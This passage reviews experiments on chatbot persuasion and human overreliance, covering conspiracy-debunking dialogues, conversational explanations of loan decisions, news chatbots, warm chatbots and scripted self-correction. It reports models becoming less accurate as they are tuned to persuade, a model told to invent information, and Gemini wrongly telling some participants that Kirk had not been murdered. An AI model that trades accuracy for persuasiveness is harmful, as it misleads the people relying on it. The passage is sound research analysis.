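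Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies, and having the model supply facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

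| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people (Llama models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

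The strategy of supplying facts also reduced accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o used it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

The last two rows of the table suggest that being false does not make a claim more persuasive. Training can make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, and telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The more likely explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims quickly also makes more inaccurate ones.

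This shouldn't reassure someone checking facts, because listeners don't seem to have penalised the inaccurate claims either. The researchers estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would contain about 22 factual claims, of which six or seven (29.7%) would be inaccurate, and would move opinion 15.9 points. An average conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate, and moved opinion 9.4 points.

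### When movement towards the model counts as accuracy

A conversation that lowers belief in a false theory makes the person more accurate. The researchers chose a subject on which most of the participants' theories were false. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a separate model with web search judged 73% of the theories false or mostly false, 15% partly true and 10% plausible or mostly true, with the rest too vague to judge. GPT-5.2 had instructions to argue against every theory.

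Among people with false or mostly false theories, the dialogue lowered belief by 14.0 points relative to the unrelated chat and the message lowered it by 12.4, about 89% as much. A rough calculation from these figures and the overall averages puts the effect on the other theories at about 11 points for the dialogue and between 4 and 5 for the message. If so, the message moved people mainly when they were wrong, while the dialogue moved them nearly as much when they may have been partly right. The calculation rests on 240 people in three groups and one model's judgment of what is true, so it is only a reason to run a proper test.

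In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. Leaving out the seven of these participants who were in the main analysis barely changed the results, and seven people are too few to measure how the error affected their beliefs.

How much a persuasive format helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose it moves people *m* points towards its verdict whether the verdict is right or wrong, and it is right on a share *p* of both true and false claims. The average rating of true claims then rises by *m*(2*p* − 1), and the average rating of false claims falls by the same amount. Discernment, the gap between the two, changes by 2*m*(2*p* − 1). With the movements from the GPT-5.2 experiment, 13.1 points for the dialogue and 10.3 for the message, the results would be:

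| Model is right on | Change in discernment, dialogue | Change in discernment, one message |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of claims | +26.2 | +20.6 |
| 90% | +21.0 | +16.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −10.5 | −8.2 |

The more persuasive format does more good overall when the model is right more than half the time, and more harm when it is right less than half the time. But whatever the model's overall accuracy, dialogue misleads people more than a single message does on the claims the model gets wrong.

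The assumption that wrong verdicts move people as much as right ones is probably too pessimistic for conspiracy theories. In the two experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, belief that the Moon landings were fake fell by about 21 points. Belief in theories about MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments, did not fall at all, though only 17 people named one. Debunking a theory that is partly true seems harder. The difference between the effects of right and wrong verdicts may be smaller than this suggests, since Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which models also raised people's belief in well-known conspiracy theories. On political issues, models persuaded people of both left-wing and right-wing positions that the researchers had picked in advance.

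Lower belief in later theories has the same ambiguity. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had argued with Gemini had about half the odds of the others of thinking that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no measurable effect on suspicions about a later mass shooting. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, but after the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Both follow-ups measured suspicion but didn't test whether people could tell a real cover-up from an imagined one.

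Some of the arguments that changed minds would help a person judge for herself. Costello, Pennycook and Rand sorted the claims in their conversations by type. The number of specific facts did not predict how far belief fell, unlike the total number of claims on political issues. Belief did fall further when more of the claims were about what would follow if the theory were true, for example that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for over 50 years if the Moon landings were fake. A reader can weigh that argument using what she already knows, but she has to trust or look up the model's claim that the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000°C.

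## How conversation raises trust and confidence

A conversation can also change how much the verifier trusts the system and how sure she is of her own judgment. Her trust and confidence affect whether she checks the next answer, even when they don't change her verdict on the current claim.

Jaidka and Cai (2026), in *Why we believe chatbots*, define trust in a chatbot as a willingness to accept and act on its output without independently checking it. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, the behaviour that may follow from it. Trust and reliance often differ. They cite a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two-thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

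Jaidka and Cai review several reasons why people might trust a chatbot more than it deserves. One is fluency, because people more readily believe what is easy to read. In older experiments, people judged statements in a legible font to be truer than those in a harder one, and rhyming sayings to be more accurate than non-rhyming ones with the same meaning. Another is social habit, because people apply the rules of human conversation to somewhat humanlike computers and so take politeness and quick replies as signs of competence. Fluency raises trust in a static explanation by the same model about as much as in a chat, whereas social habit should raise trust mainly in the chat.

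Earlier research suggested that conversation makes people feel better about their results. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a comparison of Microsoft's Bing Chat and Bing Search over 24 tasks. People were more satisfied with the chat and felt more successful, but performed no better. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Anderl and others, which found that information seemed more credible in a conversation than in static text such as Wikipedia, and that people were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation.

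### The same explanations on a dashboard and in a chat

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI means explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) kept the explanations the same and varied how people accessed them. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using profiles with eleven features, including income, loan amount and credit history. Participants decided alone, saw an AI system's prediction, and then decided again. The system was right 70% of the time.

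A control group saw only the prediction. The other four groups could also explore it with the same five methods. These showed, for example, which features influenced the prediction most, or the smallest change to the profile that would reverse it.

- **Dashboard:** a screen with a tab for each method.
- **Scripted chat:** a chatbot that offered set questions as buttons and menus.
- **Scripted chat on own reasons:** the same chatbot, which also steered people towards the three features they had named as most important in their first decision.
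- **GPT-4 chat:** a chatbot that accepted typed questions, ran a suitable method and explained the result in its own words.

| | Agreed with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
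| Scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat on own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations followed the AI more than the control group did and were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). Every group scored below 70%, the accuracy people would have reached by accepting every prediction.

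The scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any of these measures of reliance, so most of the harm came with the explanations, whether people saw them in a chat or on the dashboard. The chats took people longer, probably in part because they had to view at least two kinds of explanation before moving on.

GPT-4 chat users kept a right answer only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for dashboard users, a significant difference. The chat users were the only group that could ask questions in their own words, so their condition comes closest to interactive questioning. But GPT-4 also wrote extra text about each result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking freely from the effect of reading more fluent prose.

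There are other reasons for caution about the size of the gap. The AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. Anyone who started with the same three mistakes as the AI had none. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that their preregistration did not cover.

He and colleagues write in their abstract that the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their statistical tests give little support for this. Reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard group and the two scripted chat groups. All three groups rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chat groups' ratings were not significantly higher than the dashboard group's. Ratings of the system's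 reliability and of overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

Trust ratings also matched behaviour poorly. The GPT-4 group abandoned the most correct answers, even though it tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, a difference that was not significant.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues think that the explanations created an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion in 2002. They had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, write out how the devices work, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were usually lower.

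A similar test would have suited the loan experiment. Participants could have rated how well they understood the AI system, predicted its answers for some new applicants, and then rated their understanding again. He and colleagues did not include one, so the illusion is their interpretation of the results and not something they measured.

The researchers' closest evidence comes from comparing the three features that participants named as most important to their own decisions with the features that had counted most in the system's prediction. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the system's significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations, although the group found the explanations about as clear, complete and useful. This would be expected if GPT-4's fluent replies made people feel informed without improving their understanding. But a participant might know that the system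 depends on credit history and still think that income matters more, and the comparison would count her as having misunderstood.

Participants who reported more understanding and trust also relied more on wrong advice. He and colleagues treat this as a sign that the interfaces worked by persuading people. However, participants who scored higher on a general tendency to trust automation also reported more understanding and trust, and they followed the AI more often. That tendency could produce the correlation even if nobody was under an illusion.

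A simpler explanation is that people treated an accurate account of the system's reasoning as evidence that its conclusion was right. If the AI rejects a reliable borrower because he has no credit history, a participant who asks which feature counted most will correctly learn that it was credit history. But she could get an equally accurate answer about a correct rejection, so the answer does little to help her judge whether this one is correct. People could rely too much on such answers even if they understood the system as well as they thought.

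The loan task is also only partly comparable to fact-checking. Participants could see all the available facts about an applicant, and their questions were about how the model worked. The results probably carry over to fact-checkers who ask the model for its reasons, as in "Why do you think the drug left the market in 2011?" They provide little evidence about what happens when someone asks for the regulator's notice, because a document could contradict the model and none of the five methods could supply one.

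### Political news as a list or a chat

Jaidka and colleagues report that, in the earlier experiment on political information they cite, chatbot users were more confident and felt better informed than list readers, despite showing less discernment. The detailed results in that experiment's supplement support the claim about confidence much better than the claim about discernment.

Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) recruited 922 people in the United States and India for *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, and most of the analyses include 894 or 895 of them. The sample was unusual, since about 95% of the Indian participants reported a master's degree or a doctorate. The researchers found news articles through either Google News or a GPT-4o-based search procedure, then gave people either a static list or a chatbot that drew on the articles. Llama-3.1-70B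 ran the chatbots for both sources.

The table shows how much each group differed from the remaining group, which by elimination read a list from Google News. The differences are roughly in standard deviations.

| | GPT-4o list | GPT-4o chatbot | Google News chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +0.01 | +0.19 (significant) | +0.18 (significant) |
| Knowledge | +0.05 | +0.41 (significant) | +0.33 (significant) |
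| Discernment | −0.15 | −0.19 (significant) | −0.06 |

Both chatbots raised confidence by about the same amount, and the GPT-4o list did not raise it. This is fairly good evidence that the conversation caused the increase.

Discernment followed a different pattern, with people who read the GPT-4o list losing nearly as much as people who used the GPT-4o chatbot. The gap of about 0.05 between them is half the standard error of either estimate, so it could easily be due to chance. The articles probably matter more than the format here, because a separate audit in the same paper found that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News. In a more recent summary, Jaidka and Cai also link the loss to the GPT-4o search procedure. They add that people rated its results as no less credible than those from Google News, so the weaker articles did not make them more wary.

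It is unclear whether discernment fell. The supplement labels the measure "susceptibility" to misinformation in one table and "discernment" in another, so a minus sign could mean either an improvement or a decline. With the GPT-4o chatbot, women's scores rose by 0.09 and men's fell by 0.33. The abstract of *Chatbot-guided Search* reports that GPT-4o users showed lower discernment and that accuracy declined more among participants who were not men, but the tables cannot support both claims. If higher scores are better, GPT-4o users did show lower discernment, but men did worse than women. If higher scores are worse, women did worse than men, but GPT-4o users as a whole did better than the comparison group.

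The result for knowledge is also unclear. The researchers describe the gains as "reported", and Jaidka and colleagues call them "perceived", but the supplement contains multiple-choice questions with an answer key. If the knowledge measure is a score on those questions, chatbot users did learn more, although the chatbots' instructions included the questions that each person had answered before the conversation. Some of the users' extra confidence would be justified in that case.

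British trials give some reason to doubt that conversation with a chatbot makes people worse judges of political claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recorded 2,858 people's beliefs about true and false claims on immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. Participants then researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. The main finding is the paper's title, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). The trials didn't include a fixed explanation, so they don't show whether reading one would have worked as well.

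### A warm chatbot that is wrong half the time

Tone can also affect trust, and researchers can vary it while giving people the same answers. Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, such as what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. A chatbot on the same page answered each question and got three right. Four of the six possible wrong answers would be hard to spot without looking them up, since they named a plausible company, country or date. The chatbot's style was neutral for some participants and warm for others.

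Participants could ask the chatbot more questions and use any other source. Earlier experiments had usually relied on people's own reports of whether they checked, but Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the pages people visited.

People still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. Someone who decides in advance how much to check will put as much effort into checking the chatbot's right answers as its wrong ones.

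The payment may have discouraged checking. Participants received £0.10 for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they were right. In the maze experiments, people overrelied more when correct answers earned less, so people with more at stake might have checked more often. Participants also had to confirm which option the chatbot had chosen before moving on, which drew their attention to its answer.

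People agreed with the warm chatbot more than with the neutral one when the answer was wrong. Yazan and colleagues call warmth's effect on reliance indirect because it came from this increased agreement. Whether the effect is direct or indirect hardly matters to a fact-checker, since agreeing with a wrong answer is overreliance by definition.

The effect of warmth may not depend on conversation. The chatbot displayed its answer by default and participants did not have to reply, so some may have only read a friendly paragraph. A static explanation can also be friendly, and a developer could remove a chatbot's warmth while still letting people ask questions.

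Participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search were not. This is a correlation, because participants chose whether and where to check. People who think of asking a second chatbot may know more about how chatbots fail, and Yazan and colleagues found that knowledge of chatbots improved accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. People may also have turned to web search for the questions they found hardest. In the exam experiments described earlier, long conversations seemed to lead to wrong answers because people had them about harder questions.

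Even if a second AI did help, the benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use than in the experiment. The researchers chose which answers would be wrong, so another chatbot was not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Outside the experiment, models with similar training might make the same mistakes.

Searching the web can also strengthen people's belief in false claims. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which people who searched online became 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study became surer of GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online.

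### A chatbot that corrects its own mistake

The way a person learns of a chatbot's error may affect whether they keep trusting it. Sen and Lee (2026) tested this in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* with 120 people and a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew asked about people's favourite dishes and said it liked Italian food. It then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and went back to small talk.

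A third of the participants then read a correction on a web page. Another third got it from a second chatbot, "Dr. Kerry", which the researchers presented as an expert. The rest got it from Drew, the first chatbot.

| Rating of Drew (1–7) | Web page corrected it | Dr. Kerry corrected it | Drew corrected itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.76 | 4.79 | 5.59 |
| Expertise | 4.78 | 4.72 | 5.52 |

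Sen and Lee report that all three corrections reduced belief in the false statement equally well. With 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences, so it may have missed a small advantage for one of them. Still, the result agrees with the three-country trial, in which a conversation added little to a written correction.

The groups differed more in their ratings of Drew. People who heard the correction from Drew rated it about 0.8 points higher on both scales than the other two groups did (p between 0.02 and 0.04). After correcting itself, Drew scored 5.52 for expertise, nearly as high as Dr. Kerry's 5.59 among those Dr. Kerry had corrected. Participants described the self-correction as a sign of honesty. One wrote that Drew's later responses had "reinforced my trust in him providing accurate information".

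Sen and Lee conclude that, of the three correction methods, only self-correction does not damage a chatbot's credibility. Their design doesn't quite show this, because they measured credibility only once, at the end, and had no group in which the chatbot made no error. The other two methods may have lowered the chatbot's ratings, or self-correction may have raised them. The reported statistics also imply that the main comparison covers 102 people, not 120.

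All three groups had the same evidence about Drew's knowledge, because they had all seen it confidently state something false a few minutes before. The self-correction would justify a higher rating only if it were evidence that Drew could detect its own errors, and it wasn't, because the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction. Real chatbots do sometimes correct themselves, but in the tests with objections, some models abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones. A verifier who trusts a model more whenever it admits a mistake could therefore end up placing the most trust in the model that changes its answers most readily.

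People who felt a stronger social connection with the chatbot, Drew, also changed their belief more, but only when the correction came from Drew. Sen and Lee suggest that developers build rapport before a chatbot delivers corrections, to make the corrections more effective. The experiment did not test whether rapport also makes a chatbot's errors more convincing. It easily could, because people in these conversations could judge which of Drew's statements was true only by how much they trusted it.
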